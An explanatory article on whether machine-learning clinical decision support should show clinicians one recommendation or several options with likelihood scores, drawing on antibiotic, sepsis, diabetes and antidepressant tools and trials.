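# Showing clinicians several options with likelihood-of-appropriateness scores in machine-learning decision support

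## What decision support can show a clinician

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient, while leaving the decision to the clinician. In the usual definition, given in *A nonparametric Bayesian method of translating machine learning scores to probabilities*, the program matches the patient's characteristics against a computerised store of knowledge and presents an assessment or recommendation. Some people use the term more broadly. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cites a federal report that also counted order sets, documentation templates and reference material. The argument over formats concerns the narrower kind, where the output is about one patient.

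Older systems followed rules that experts wrote by hand, such as a warning whenever a doctor orders two drugs that interact. Machine-learning systems use a statistical model fit to the records of past patients. Corbin, Sung and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized antibiograms for machine learning driven antibiotic selection*, built one for infections. They took 8,342 infections from Stanford emergency departments and used culture results to label each of 12 antibiotic choices as active or inactive against each infection. A culture is a laboratory test that grows the bacteria from a sample and shows which antibiotics stop them. They then trained a separate model for each choice to predict whether it would be active, using the age, diagnoses, earlier cultures, laboratory results and vital signs on record when the doctor ordered the first injected antibiotic. For a new patient, the models estimate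 the probability that each of the 12 choices will be active, possibly days before the culture is ready.

How to display the 12 probabilities is a separate design decision. The screen could show the doctor all 12 numbers, a short list or the name of one drug.

Most tools in use show a number. Gray, Page and colleagues reviewed 130 tools in *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a December 2024 preprint. Each tool was in clinical use, validated in practice or publicly available. Of these, 47 estimate the risk of a condition, 34 help with diagnosis, 24 predict the outcome after an intervention and only 8 recommend an intervention. Of the 96 tools that show a number, 71 show a probability, and 33 show a category such as "high risk" alongside the number.

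El Miayar and Berrado (2026), in *Why health recommender systems struggle to reach clinical practice*, reviewed 136 systems and found that 65.4% produce a ranked list, 31.6% a risk score or prediction, and 26.5% a care plan or decision policy (some produce more than one). Most of the systems (88.2%) were research prototypes, 3.7% had been deployed, and some were for patients rather than clinicians. The review excluded studies that only made predictions, so its high share of ranked lists describes recommender research, not decision support in general.

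### Where the output enters the consultation

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, describe what they call the standard model. An algorithm uses data from the electronic record to produce a recommendation. The clinician considers it alongside the examination and the conversation with the patient, then accepts it or replaces it with their own decision. In their diabetes example, the software recommends starting insulin, and the clinician, who knows the patient's circumstances and wishes, may override it. A clinician can also decide first and look at the software afterwards. That works well enough when the two agree, but when they disagree the clinician must still choose whether to accept the recommendation or override it.

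Lawton and colleagues prefer an alternative in which the software gives its output earlier in the decision. The diabetes software would predict blood test results or the risk of a heart attack for each treatment, and it might not recommend any of them. The clinician and patient would discuss the predictions and then decide.

Lawton and colleagues regard the recommend-and-accept arrangement as the most common. Gray and colleagues' count only partly supports this, because so few of the tools they counted recommend an intervention. But diagnostic tools are common, and one that returns a single disease puts the clinician in much the same position.

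A list falls somewhere between these two arrangements. The clinician has to choose, but from candidates that the software has already picked out.

### One patient on five screens

This case and its numbers are invented. A hospital patient has a kidney infection and needs treatment before the urine culture result arrives in two days. A model estimates the probability that each of four antibiotics will work against the bacterium: meropenem 0.98, gentamicin 0.91, ceftriaxone 0.86 and ciprofloxacin 0.74.

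| Format | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Single recommendation | One drug. Meropenem, if the software simply takes the highest probability; perhaps ceftriaxone, if its designers built in other considerations |
| Unscored ranked list | 1. Meropenem, 2. Gentamicin, 3. Ceftriaxone, 4. Ciprofloxacin |
| Scored list | Meropenem 0.98, gentamicin 0.91, ceftriaxone 0.86, ciprofloxacin 0.74 |
| Prediction set | Meropenem, gentamicin and ceftriaxone, say, with ciprofloxacin left out; the list for the next patient may be longer or shorter |
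| Outcome forecasts | All four drugs in alphabetical order, each with the chance that it clears the infection, the chance of kidney injury and the chance of a later bowel infection; no drug marked as preferred |

A single recommendation is the quickest to read but leaves out the most information, including how close the second-best option was. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a slide presentation, includes an example of such software, which recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use.

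Unscored ranked lists are familiar from diagnosis. *Design, implementation, and evaluation of the computer-aided clinical decision support system* (Miyachi, Ishii and Torigoe, 2023) describes a system in which a physician enters symptoms, findings and test results and gets a ranked list of possible diseases. A ranking shows the order of the options but not how far apart their scores are. In the invented case, the gap between gentamicin and ceftriaxone is 0.05 and the gap between ceftriaxone and ciprofloxacin is 0.12, but the two gaps look the same on the screen.

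Adding scores to a ranked list shows how far apart the options are. If the model's probabilities are accurate, among 100 patients like this one, meropenem would be inactive against the bacterium in about 2, ceftriaxone in about 14 and ciprofloxacin in about 26. The figure beside each drug is its likelihood-of-appropriateness score, where "appropriate" means only that the drug is active against the bacterium. Other models define the word differently, so their scores estimate something else.

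Both kinds of list can have a fixed length. A top-k list shows the k options that the model ranks highest, so a top-3 list has three entries for every patient. The length of a prediction set varies. The designer chooses how often the set must contain the right answer, a rate called coverage, and a statistical procedure makes the set as long as that rate requires. For treatments, someone first has to define the right answer. If it is the drug that an infection specialist would choose, the set for the invented patient might well contain three drugs, but if it is any drug that works, meropenem alone meets a 95% target.

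Outcome forecasts use much the same predictions as a scored list but present them differently. A scored list uses gentamicin's 0.91 to rank it among the options, whereas a forecast display shows the 0.91 beside the risk to the kidneys and lets clinicians weigh the two. *Lung Cancer Assistant*, which presents a prototype for the team meetings where specialists choose cancer treatments, gives one reason to show forecasts without recommending a treatment. The system could recommend whichever treatment maximised expected survival, but those recommendations were of limited use because its data lacked other factors that bear on the choice. The survival predictions could still help the specialists compare treatments.

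### Why the highest score need not mark the best choice

Meropenem has the highest probability of being appropriate in the hypothetical case, but many doctors would avoid it. It acts against a very wide range of bacteria, and hospitals limit such drugs because heavy use breeds resistance. Gentamicin ranks second but can harm the kidneys, which are already infected in this patient. Ceftriaxone, third on the list, is a reasonable choice if the patient is stable. If the patient is deteriorating fast, the probabilities are the same, but a 14% chance that ceftriaxone fails may be too high, and the doctor may choose meropenem.

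A program that only maximises the chance of covering each infection will prescribe the broadest drugs to every patient. Corbin and colleagues faced this problem when they simulated prescribing with their models, and prevented it by limiting how often the program could use each antibiotic. In the first simulation, the program had to use each antibiotic exactly as often as the doctors had, and could change only which patient received which.

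In statistical decision theory, as Gray and colleagues explain, a probability leads to a decision only when combined with a function that assigns values to the possible results, and such functions are hard to estimate. Howard, Green and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate one in *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection*. They asked 49 UK prescribers to rank fictional antibiotics that differed in toxicity, cost, availability as tablets and World Health Organization category (Access, Watch or Reserve, with Access for the drugs the organization most wants doctors to use). They used the rankings to work out how much each property counted. Toxicity counted most heavily against a drug, and cost hardly mattered. The algorithm then combined these weights with predictions for 13 real antibiotics, giving more weight to the chance of success when the patient was more severely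 ill.

Howard and colleagues also ran the algorithm with the weights of one specialty at a time. Nitrofurantoin had the highest typical value under most specialties' weights, but gentamicin ranked first under those of intensive-care doctors or surgeons. The groups were small (nine intensive-care doctors and nine from urology and general surgery), so we can have little confidence in the exact rankings. But the patients and predictions were the same in every run, so the top-ranked drug changed only because the weights did.

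### Diagnosis and treatment

Clinicians can usually check a diagnosis. For example, surgery, a scan or the course of the illness will often show whether a patient has appendicitis. When the candidate diseases exclude one another, their probabilities must add up to 1. Researchers can then count how often the true disease ranked first or was on the list at all. But a patient can have two diseases at once, and reference tests can err. Corbin and colleagues point out that a negative culture does not rule out an infection at a site that nobody sampled.

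The four antibiotic probabilities add up to 3.49, which is more than 1 because one bacterium can be vulnerable to several drugs. Several options can therefore be right at the same time, as is often the case in treatment decisions. Some options are near-equivalent, with expected results that differ too little for the model to rank one above another. Others differ in ways that patients value differently, such as side effects or a longer hospital stay. The evidence is also limited, because the record shows what happened under the treatment the patient received, but not normally what would have happened under another.

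Researchers who score treatment decisions need a substitute for a known right answer. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians to select an antidepressant for written cases of depression and measured accuracy as agreement with a consensus of expert psychopharmacologists. This measure is sensible, and perhaps the only practical one, but a clinician can be scored as wrong for choosing a drug that would have served the patient equally well.

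Antibiotic choices are easier to check than most treatment decisions. After two days, the culture shows which of the four drugs would have acted against the bacterium, including the three the patient never received, so that part of the decision can be checked as readily as a diagnosis. The culture cannot show whether a better chance of success was worth the extra resistance or the risk to the kidneys, and competent doctors may disagree about that.

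### Relying on the software too much or too little

Clinicians over-rely on decision support when they follow wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject correct advice. Much over-reliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's suggestions more weight than they deserve. The FDA distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, the clinician acts on incorrect advice, as when software recommends ceftriaxone and the doctor prescribes it despite a severe allergy noted in the patient's file. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. For example, a doctor might not adjust a gentamicin dose for poor kidney function because they have come to expect a warning in such cases.

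Frequent alerts that are seldom relevant can wear clinicians out and lower their trust, leading to under-reliance, according to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of 30 years of research. In treatment decisions, the terms "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" need careful use. A doctor who overrides a recommendation for ceftriaxone and gives meropenem may be rejecting good advice, or may be more worried about this patient than the designers were about the average one.

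A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the options it scores at 0.8 prove appropriate. Without calibration, a scored list can mislead even a careful reader, since ceftriaxone might be scored at 0.86 but work in only 70% of such patients.

The FDA once held, in its 2022 guidance, that automation bias may be more likely when software gives one specific output than when it gives a list of options. *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes this guidance. The prediction is plausible, but it depends on clinicians weighing the options on a list instead of taking the top one, and each further option is another chance to pick a bad one. Which format leads to better decisions, and at what risk, therefore has to be tested.

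## The case for one recommendation

Sometimes there is only one good option. US guidelines for syphilis in pregnancy recommend only penicillin, and a pregnant patient who is allergic to it undergoes desensitisation so that she can take it. Software that had to show three options for this patient would need to include two drugs that the guidelines do not recommend, and neither would help the doctor.

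Industry and policymakers objected that the FDA's earlier insistence on lists of options, which the agency relaxed in 2026, forced developers to "engineer artificial choice" where guidelines clearly supported one path (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026, *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*). The objection is sound, but it only covers decisions with one suitable option. Someone has to establish that only one option is suitable before the software can leave out the others.

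Emergencies also favour a single recommendation. In anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can close the airway within minutes, the first treatment is an injection of adrenaline, and a doctor who stops to compare it with other drugs may delay it too long. Even when several treatments are reasonable, starting one immediately may be better than starting a slightly better one ten minutes later. But a hurried doctor has less time to notice a wrong recommendation, so this argument depends on the software being accurate in emergencies.

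A list also takes more effort to read. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose treatments for written cases of sepsis, the life-threatening organ failure that can follow an infection. Some saw one recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and others saw options to avoid. Six physicians, five of whom had seen options to consider, described confusion or discomfort when the options diverged. One called it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Seven wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, five of them after seeing a single recommendation. The researchers suggest that a simple display leaves physicians more attention for the patient. That is plausible, but the evidence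 is about a dozen comments from the 158 physicians who wrote any. Physicians frustrated by opposing options may also be learning, correctly, that the case is uncertain.

The most general argument for one recommendation is that the model may be better than the doctor at making the final comparison between treatments. A model that estimates the result of every treatment has already compared them, possibly using more past patients than any one doctor has treated. A list leaves the last part of that comparison to the doctor, which is a mistake if the model does it better. Doctors' choices have room for improvement. Without advice, the physicians in the sepsis experiment chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for each case, and only 47.1% of their choices matched those a panel of five experts had rated best.

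### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, a research system for treating sepsis, is a clear example of software that compares the treatment options and reports only the one it ranks highest. In intensive care, doctors give patients with sepsis intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little treatment can deprive the organs of blood and too much can damage them, and doctors disagree about the right balance for a given patient.

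*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy to maximise a reward that may come only after many steps. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. The researchers divided the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital into four-hour blocks, each described by 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm grouped similar blocks into 750 patient states. The researchers sorted the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, with "none" as the lowest, which gives 25 possible combinations.

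The program counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each combination. A patient who survived for 90 days earned a reward of +100, and one who died earned −100. From these counts and rewards the program calculated the value Q of giving combination a to a patient in state s:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × max Q(s′, a′)]

The sum runs over every state s′ the patient might enter next. T is the probability of entering that state, R is the reward on arrival (zero until the patient survives or dies), and the last term is the value of the best combination available there, discounted slightly because it comes later. A combination therefore scores well if it tends to lead to states from which patients survive, even if it does not improve their blood pressure immediately. In each state, the policy picks the combination with the highest Q.

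The researchers tested the policy on the records of 79,073 admissions to other US intensive care units. On a scale from −100 to +100, their median estimate of its value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the recommendations.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) describes a common criticism that the system's advice often differs from what clinicians at the bedside think best. In the test records, for instance, patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, but the policy would have given vasopressors 30% of the time. Some disagreement is necessary if the system is to improve on doctors' decisions, but it is a problem when the system recommends treatments that doctors seldom give, because the records contain little evidence about them.

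The method of testing makes this worse. The researchers estimated the policy's value without treating anyone according to it, by giving more weight to past patients whose doctors had happened to do what it recommends. If the recommendations are unusual, the estimate depends on few patients, who may differ from the rest. Jeter and colleagues, who tried to reproduce the work on a smaller group of patients, found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors by this method. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug score reflects only patients who received neither treatment, who were the healthiest. They argued that the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This is a reasonable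 answer to the specific charge, but the no-drug result still shows that the method can mislead badly.

They also pointed out that they had restricted the program to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended combination more than 5% of the time. But 5% is a low threshold, and in the other 237 states, almost a third, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, treats a policy's distance from past practice as a sign of how much of it remains untested.

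Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the system was far from ready for clinical use. According to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a trial registry entry, the investigators showed its output to off-duty clinicians and then planned to run it at the bedside in four UK intensive care units.

### When a list does worse than its first item

Suppose that a hypothetical model's first choice is right in 85% of cases and its top three options include the right answer in 98%. The patient receives only the option the clinician picks, so wrong picks can erase the list's 13-percentage-point advantage. If clinicians pick correctly 80% of the time when the right answer is on the list, they are right in 0.98 × 0.80 = 78% of cases, which is worse than always following the first choice. Showing the list improves on that only if clinicians pick correctly in more than 0.85/0.98, or about 87%, of the cases where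 the list includes the right answer.

Showing several options needs strong justification because clinicians have much more to lose than to gain by departing from the first choice. In 100 cases, the first choice is right in 85, the second or third is right in 13, and all three are wrong in 2. A clinician who always takes the top item gets 85 right with either format. Choosing a lower item can help in only 13 cases and can do harm in 85. A clinician who finds the right answer in half of the 13 will still do worse overall if they abandon a correct first choice in more than 6 of the 85. The list therefore helps clinicians who have relevant information that the model lacks, and harms those who depart from its first choice without good reason.

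Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, express the same dependence with a choice function, the probability that a clinician will pick each item on a list. A list that contains a best treatment may also contain poor ones, so coverage alone does not determine its value. Since nobody knows the real choice function in advance, they propose testing lists under simple substitutes. One assumes that clinicians pick at random, which gives a lower bound if they actually choose better than chance. In the example above, that bound is only 33%. Another assumes that they pick each item in proportion to how often doctors have given that treatment to similar patients.

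The 87% threshold also depends on the assumptions that clinicians always follow a single recommendation and never consider options outside a list. The table shows how the threshold changes if either assumption is wrong.

| What clinicians do | Right with one recommendation | Correct picks the list needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the recommendation; never look beyond the list | 85% | 86.7% |
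| Reject 10% of right recommendations and correct 20% of wrong ones | 79.5% | 81.1% |
| Reject 2% of right recommendations and correct 40% of wrong ones | 89.3% | 91.1% |
| Always follow the recommendation, but find the right answer half the time when the list lacks it | 85% | 85.7% |

The threshold for the list is lower when clinicians reject too much good advice and higher when they are good at spotting bad advice. Looking beyond the list hardly matters here, because the right answer is missing from it in only 2% of cases. It would matter more if the answer were missing in 10% of cases. The threshold would then be 94.4% for clinicians who never looked further and 88.9% for those who found half of the missing answers.

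Real physicians may often depart from a recommendation. In the 2026 sepsis experiment, always following the single recommendation would have produced a top-rated treatment in 31.8% of decisions, but the physicians who saw it chose one in 56.3%. Those who saw two or three options chose a top-rated treatment in 47.9%. By these figures, physicians overcame bad advice better when they saw only one recommendation. However, the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.14), and neither group did significantly better than physicians without advice. Sivaraman and colleagues had also deliberately chosen complex cases, where the model was weak. Physicians would have much less to correct if the model were right 85% of the time.

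The calculation also treats one answer as right and all others as equally wrong. That suits most diagnoses, but it can make a list of treatments look worse than it is. If three treatments give a patient 90%, 89% and 88% chances of recovery, a doctor who chooses at random picks the best one only a third of the time, but the patient's average chance of recovery is still 89%.

### Close calls

The main objection to a single recommendation is that it hides how close the alternatives were. When Sivaraman and colleagues built a display for a version of the AI Clinician in 2023, they noticed that the model often gave similar values to several dose combinations. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues show in simulated data that different algorithms can recommend different treatments for the same patient, and they argue that this often happens because the treatments' results are statistically indistinguishable.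 The recommendation can then depend on the choice of algorithm rather than on anything about the patient.

When a model rates two treatments about equally, the harm of showing only one depends on why they are close. If the treatments are equivalent in every respect, hiding one does no harm. If they offer the same chance of survival but have different side effects, the patient loses a choice that may matter a great deal. If the model has too little data to tell them apart, one may be much better, and a doctor who knew of the uncertainty could order another test or ask a colleague.

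A second objection is that clinicians can only accept or reject a single recommendation, and get no further help if they reject it. This is true of a diagnosis or the name of a drug, since a doctor who doubts a recommendation for ceftriaxone cannot adjust it into gentamicin. It is too strong for doses, because clinicians can follow part of the advice, as many did in the 2023 study. In the 2026 experiment, when the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a plan one step away from it, such as the same amount of fluid with one vasopressor instead of none. These plans were top-rated far more often than more distant ones, though this partly depends on where the good treatments happened to be relative to the recommendation.

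Close calls also change the break-even calculation, because the averages can hide differences between clear and close cases. Suppose that in half the cases, the clear ones, the first choice is right 97% of the time and the top three include the right answer 99% of the time. In the other half, the close calls, the figures are 73% and 97%. The averages are still 85% and 98%. If clinicians pick the right answer from a list 80% of the time when it is there, they would be right in 97% of the clear cases by following one recommendation and in 78% of the close calls by using a list. Overall, they would be right in about 87% of cases, more than with either format alone, provided the software could reliably identify the close calls.

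Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the single recommendation first and letting the clinician open the alternatives. This gives the clinician less to read, but a clinician who sees no sign that the choice was close has little reason to open them.

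## The case for several options with scores

A scored list shows how close the alternatives are, which a single recommendation does not show. In the hypothetical kidney infection, for example, a doctor can decide whether avoiding gentamicin's risk to the kidneys justifies choosing ceftriaxone, which scores five percentage points lower.

The list is most useful when the options are similar on the outcome the model predicts but differ widely on others. *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, written for an experiment with physicians. Emma is a middle-aged professional with moderate to severe depression who is very worried about weight gain and sexual side effects. The researchers made up plausible predictions of remission, meaning that symptoms have all but gone, for five antidepressants, based on published research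 and expert opinion.

| Drug | Remission | Weight gain | Sexual dysfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline | 46% | 5% | 25% |
| Venlafaxine | 44% | 6.5% | 10% |
| Escitalopram | 42% | 3% | 17% |
| Mirtazapine | 41% | 50% | 3% |
| Bupropion | 39% | 1.2% | 5% |

Sertraline gives Emma the best chance of remission, but it beats venlafaxine by only two points and bupropion by seven, and it is the most likely of the five to cause sexual dysfunction. To see how much the choice depends on her priorities, suppose that her doctor gives each drug a score:

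w × P(remission) + P(no weight gain) + P(no sexual dysfunction)

Here w is how much more remission matters to Emma than avoiding either side effect. Bupropion scores highest if w is below about 2, venlafaxine if it is between about 2 and 7, and sertraline if it is above that. To estimate w, which is not in any textbook, her doctor can show Emma the table and ask her.

Software could ask Emma about her priorities and then name the best drug for her. This is a good argument for a single recommendation when the designers know what to ask, but they cannot anticipate everything that might matter, such as a bad experience with venlafaxine ten years ago that never made it into her records.

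A scored list also helps when the doctor has to rule out a drug. If the patient is allergic to the top one, the doctor can cross it off and still use the estimates for the rest, because the allergy does not change how well those drugs would work. The scores are also still useful when preferences affect the choice, but the doctor may have to distrust them after learning something new about the illness itself. Suppose the patient with the kidney infection has just left a hospital abroad where resistant bacteria are common, and the model has no record of the stay. All four probabilities may then be too high, and the drugs may even be in the wrong order.

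The argument is different for diagnosis, because a patient's preferences don't affect which disease they have. Suppose a model gives a patient with chest pain a 70% chance of a strained muscle, a 25% chance of acid reflux and a 5% chance of a torn aorta. A torn aorta can kill within hours, so despite its low score the doctor should probably order a scan before sending the patient home. Software that displayed only "strained muscle" would be right in 70% of such cases but could still be dangerous. Scores can also help the doctor choose the next test, since the most useful test is often one that distinguishes between the most likely diagnoses.

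### A diabetes dashboard

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Improve Chronic Disease Care* (2021) describes a dashboard for type 2 diabetes at University of Utah Health. Doctors monitor the disease with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. A common goal is to keep it below 7%, but about half of patients miss that goal. On the dashboard, the clinician sets a goal between 6.5% and 8.5% and a deadline of three or six months, then compares up to three drug options side by side. For each option, the dashboard shows the predicted chance of meeting the goal, the benefits, side effects, cost and insurance coverage. It predicts this chance instead of the HbA1c level partly because the developers thought patients would find it easier to understand.

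The developers began with the records of 27,904 patients, of whom 10,921 met the criteria for building and testing the models. They grouped these records by change of treatment, such as from metformin alone to metformin plus a second drug, and fitted a separate model to each group. For a new patient, the software finds the treatment changes that past patients on the same drugs made and runs the model for each one. If too few similar patients made a particular change, the software gives no prediction for it. This safeguard is important because a prediction based on a handful of patients looks as precise on a list as one based on thousands.

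The main weakness is that different treatments went to different kinds of patients. If doctors tended to add insulin when a patient's diabetes was getting out of control, insulin's predicted success rate could be low because of those patients rather than the drug. The models account for age, weight, laboratory results and other diagnoses, but the developers acknowledge that other differences may remain. This bias is especially harmful in a scored list because clinicians use the differences between scores to choose a treatment.

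Between October 2018 and December 2020, 70 people used the dashboard for 554 patients. The developers had tested the accuracy of its predictions, but not yet whether it changed doctors' choices or improved patients' blood sugar.

### A chance of remission for each antidepressant

Several antidepressants are reasonable first choices for most patients, and doctors often find one that works only by trial and error. In *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) tested software from the Canadian company Aifred Health that aims to shorten the search. It lists eight antidepressants and two combinations, each with the patient's predicted chance of remission, and puts the highest first. The developers ranked them this way in response to feedback from clinicians. The predictions come from a neural network trained on 9,042 patients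 from 21 depression studies. Other treatments in the Canadian guidelines appear on the same page without a number because the developers had too little data on them.

The investigators randomly assigned 47 clinicians to work with or without the software. Both groups received training in the guidelines and saw their patients' questionnaire answers. Twelve of the 42 patients (28.6%) whose clinicians had the software were in remission when they left the study, which lasted up to 12 weeks, compared with none of the 19 patients in the control group (p = 0.01).

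This is encouraging but weak evidence. The trial ended early because the money ran out. The investigators would have expected about 10% of the control group, or about two patients, to reach remission. If two had, the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. Clinicians with the software also recruited more patients, so they may have been more motivated in general. Many of the investigators worked for Aifred or owned shares in it.

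Even if the software helped, the scored list may not be the reason. The software also includes a step-by-step version of the treatment guidelines, which many clinicians consulted throughout the study. About two-thirds of the clinicians opened the predictions at the first visit, but hardly any did later, because the designers intended them for the initial choice of drug. The model also tended to rank escitalopram first. If the same drug comes first for most patients, a doctor learns little about a particular patient from the top of the list.

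### A list that takes account of preferences

PETRUSHKA, an antidepressant tool from the University of Oxford, gives the patient a larger part in the choice. As Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025) explain in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, the patient first says which side effects they most want to avoid. The clinician can exclude drugs that would not suit the patient's medical history or other medicines. The tool then shows the top three antidepressants. For each drug, it gives the chance of each of five side effects and uses a row of five dots to show how strongly it recommends the drug. It reveals a drug's name only after the patient and clinician have selected it, which should stop familiar names from swaying them.

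The recommendation depends on a score between 0 and 1. A third of the score reflects how well the drug should relieve the patient's symptoms, a third the chance that the patient will stop taking it, and a third its side effects. The patient's answers determine how much each side effect counts.

To predict the patient's symptoms on a given drug, the tool starts with fluoxetine, a common antidepressant:

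predicted result with drug X = predicted result with fluoxetine + difference between X and fluoxetine

The developers estimated the first term from the records of 187,757 patients in England who took fluoxetine, and the second from 130 randomised trials with about 40,000 participants. Using randomised trials largely avoids the problem with the diabetes dashboard. Patients are assigned to drugs at random, so the comparison between drugs does not depend on which patients doctors thought each one would suit.

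A PETRUSHKA score combines three predictions using weights that the developers chose, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that the patient has an 80% chance of recovery or of anything else. The number on Aifred's list is supposed to be a probability. Some software for ordering scans instead shows an expert panel's rating of how appropriate each scan is for a particular problem. All three kinds of list can look much alike on a screen.

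Andrea Cipriani and colleagues compared PETRUSHKA with usual care in a randomised trial of 520 adults in Brazil, Canada and the UK. After eight weeks, 17% of patients in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking their antidepressant, compared with 27% under usual care, according to HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*. Depression scores were similar at eight weeks, but at 24 weeks they averaged 7.1 with PETRUSHKA and 9.2 with usual care, on a scale where 27 is the most severe.

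This trial provides much better evidence than the Aifred trial because it was larger and the tool reduced a problem that patients and doctors care about. The result for depression is less certain because patients rated their own symptoms in a trial that was not double-blind, and only 129 in each group provided a score at 24 weeks.

PETRUSHKA also seems to have changed what doctors prescribed. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that the most common choices with the tool were mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine, whereas doctors in the usual-care group mostly prescribed sertraline, citalopram and fluoxetine. This fits the argument that a list can show doctors options they would not have considered, although a single recommendation for vortioxetine could do that too.

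PETRUSHKA helped in primary care, where 16% of patients stopped their drug compared with 28% under usual care, but it made no significant difference for psychiatrists' patients. Gregory Simon, who wrote an editorial on the trial, suggested that psychiatrists have less to gain because they already have more experience with antidepressants, especially newer ones. He may be right, but the trial provides little evidence for this because its main analysis included only 33 patients outside primary care. Among them, 5 of 15 stopped their drug with PETRUSHKA and 3 of 18 under usual care.

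### Predictions from language models

Researchers have also tried to use large language models to predict how patients will respond to antidepressants. *Prediction of 12-Week Remission in Patients With Depressive Disorder* (2026) tested models that work through a problem in text before answering. Across the drugs, more than 75% of the patients predicted not to reach remission did not reach it. The paper suggests using the predictions to identify patients who are unlikely to recover with standard treatment.

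That figure is less impressive than it sounds. Kleinerman and colleagues note that only a third of patients reach remission with their first treatment, so predicting failure for every patient in such a group would be right about 67% of the time. The researchers tested their predictions against known results, not in the care of new patients, so the study is evidence about predictions that a scored list could include, not about how doctors would use the list.

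### More information, fewer errors, healthier patients

Advocates of scored lists often treat three claims as one: that a list is more informative than a single recommendation, that it reduces over-reliance, and that it improves patients' health. Each could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

A scored list is more informative than a single recommendation because it includes the top option as well as alternatives that clinicians could not work out from the top option alone. This extra information is valuable only if the scores are accurate and it affects what clinicians do. Developers can check the scores' accuracy against past records, as those of the diabetes dashboard did.

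In a pilot experiment by Kleinerman and colleagues, 22 physicians chose an antidepressant for Emma and two other fictional patients, first without help and then with one of three displays. One display showed the predictions for each drug with no overall score. Another combined the predictions into a score, using weights from three senior psychiatrists, and ranked the drugs. The third also ranked the drugs, but the physicians set the weights themselves with sliders.

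| Display | Average usefulness rating (out of 5) | Physicians changed their choice |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 3.3 | 26.3% |
| Ranking with experts' weights | 3.4 | 15.8% |
| Ranking with the physician's own weights | 4.2 | 33.3% |

The physicians clearly preferred to set the weights themselves. The figures for changed choices are much less reliable, since they seem to represent only five, three and six changes. The cases also had no correct answers, so a physician who changed their choice may have switched to a worse drug. The experiment therefore shows that physicians can respond to scores, but not whether doing so improves their choices.

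To find out whether lists reduce over-reliance, researchers need to record whether clinicians follow advice that the researchers know is wrong. The antidepressant trials could not do this, because a patient who did not recover on the top-ranked drug might have done no better on another. Experiments that use written cases with known answers are better suited to this question.

The two antidepressant trials measured patients' health, but they compared a whole package with care without it. Cipriani told HCPLive that the PETRUSHKA trial cannot separate the benefit of better-matched drugs from the benefit of asking patients what they want. He said separating them would take a different design, such as a factorial trial, which tests each component with and without the other.

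The trial cannot isolate the effect of the list either. Researchers could do so by using the same model and questions for every patient, then showing some patients three drugs with scores and others only the top drug. Perhaps a tool that asked about side effects and then named one drug would have kept just as many patients on their treatment. The PETRUSHKA results are a good reason to use the tool in primary care, but they don't yet show that a list works better than a single recommendation.

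### Is the top line still a recommendation?

Critics object that a busy doctor will treat the top option in a scored list as the answer, which makes the list a single recommendation in practice. A list that ranked Emma's drugs by chance of remission, as Aifred's software does, would put sertraline first despite her worries about sexual side effects.

Advocates can accept that the top option is a recommendation and still prefer the list, because a doctor who has reason to hesitate can see the other options and what would be lost by switching. Designers can also let the clinician and patient influence the order, as PETRUSHKA does with questions about side effects and Kleinerman and colleagues did with sliders.

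This control does not suit everyone. One primary care physician in the pilot preferred the experts' ranking because "it felt like magic", and saw little point in AI if physicians had to set the weights themselves. A psychiatrist took the opposite view, saying that weighing the outcomes was "precisely the clinical work that psychiatrists should be doing". Doctors may therefore differ in whether they treat the ranked list as an answer or a starting point.

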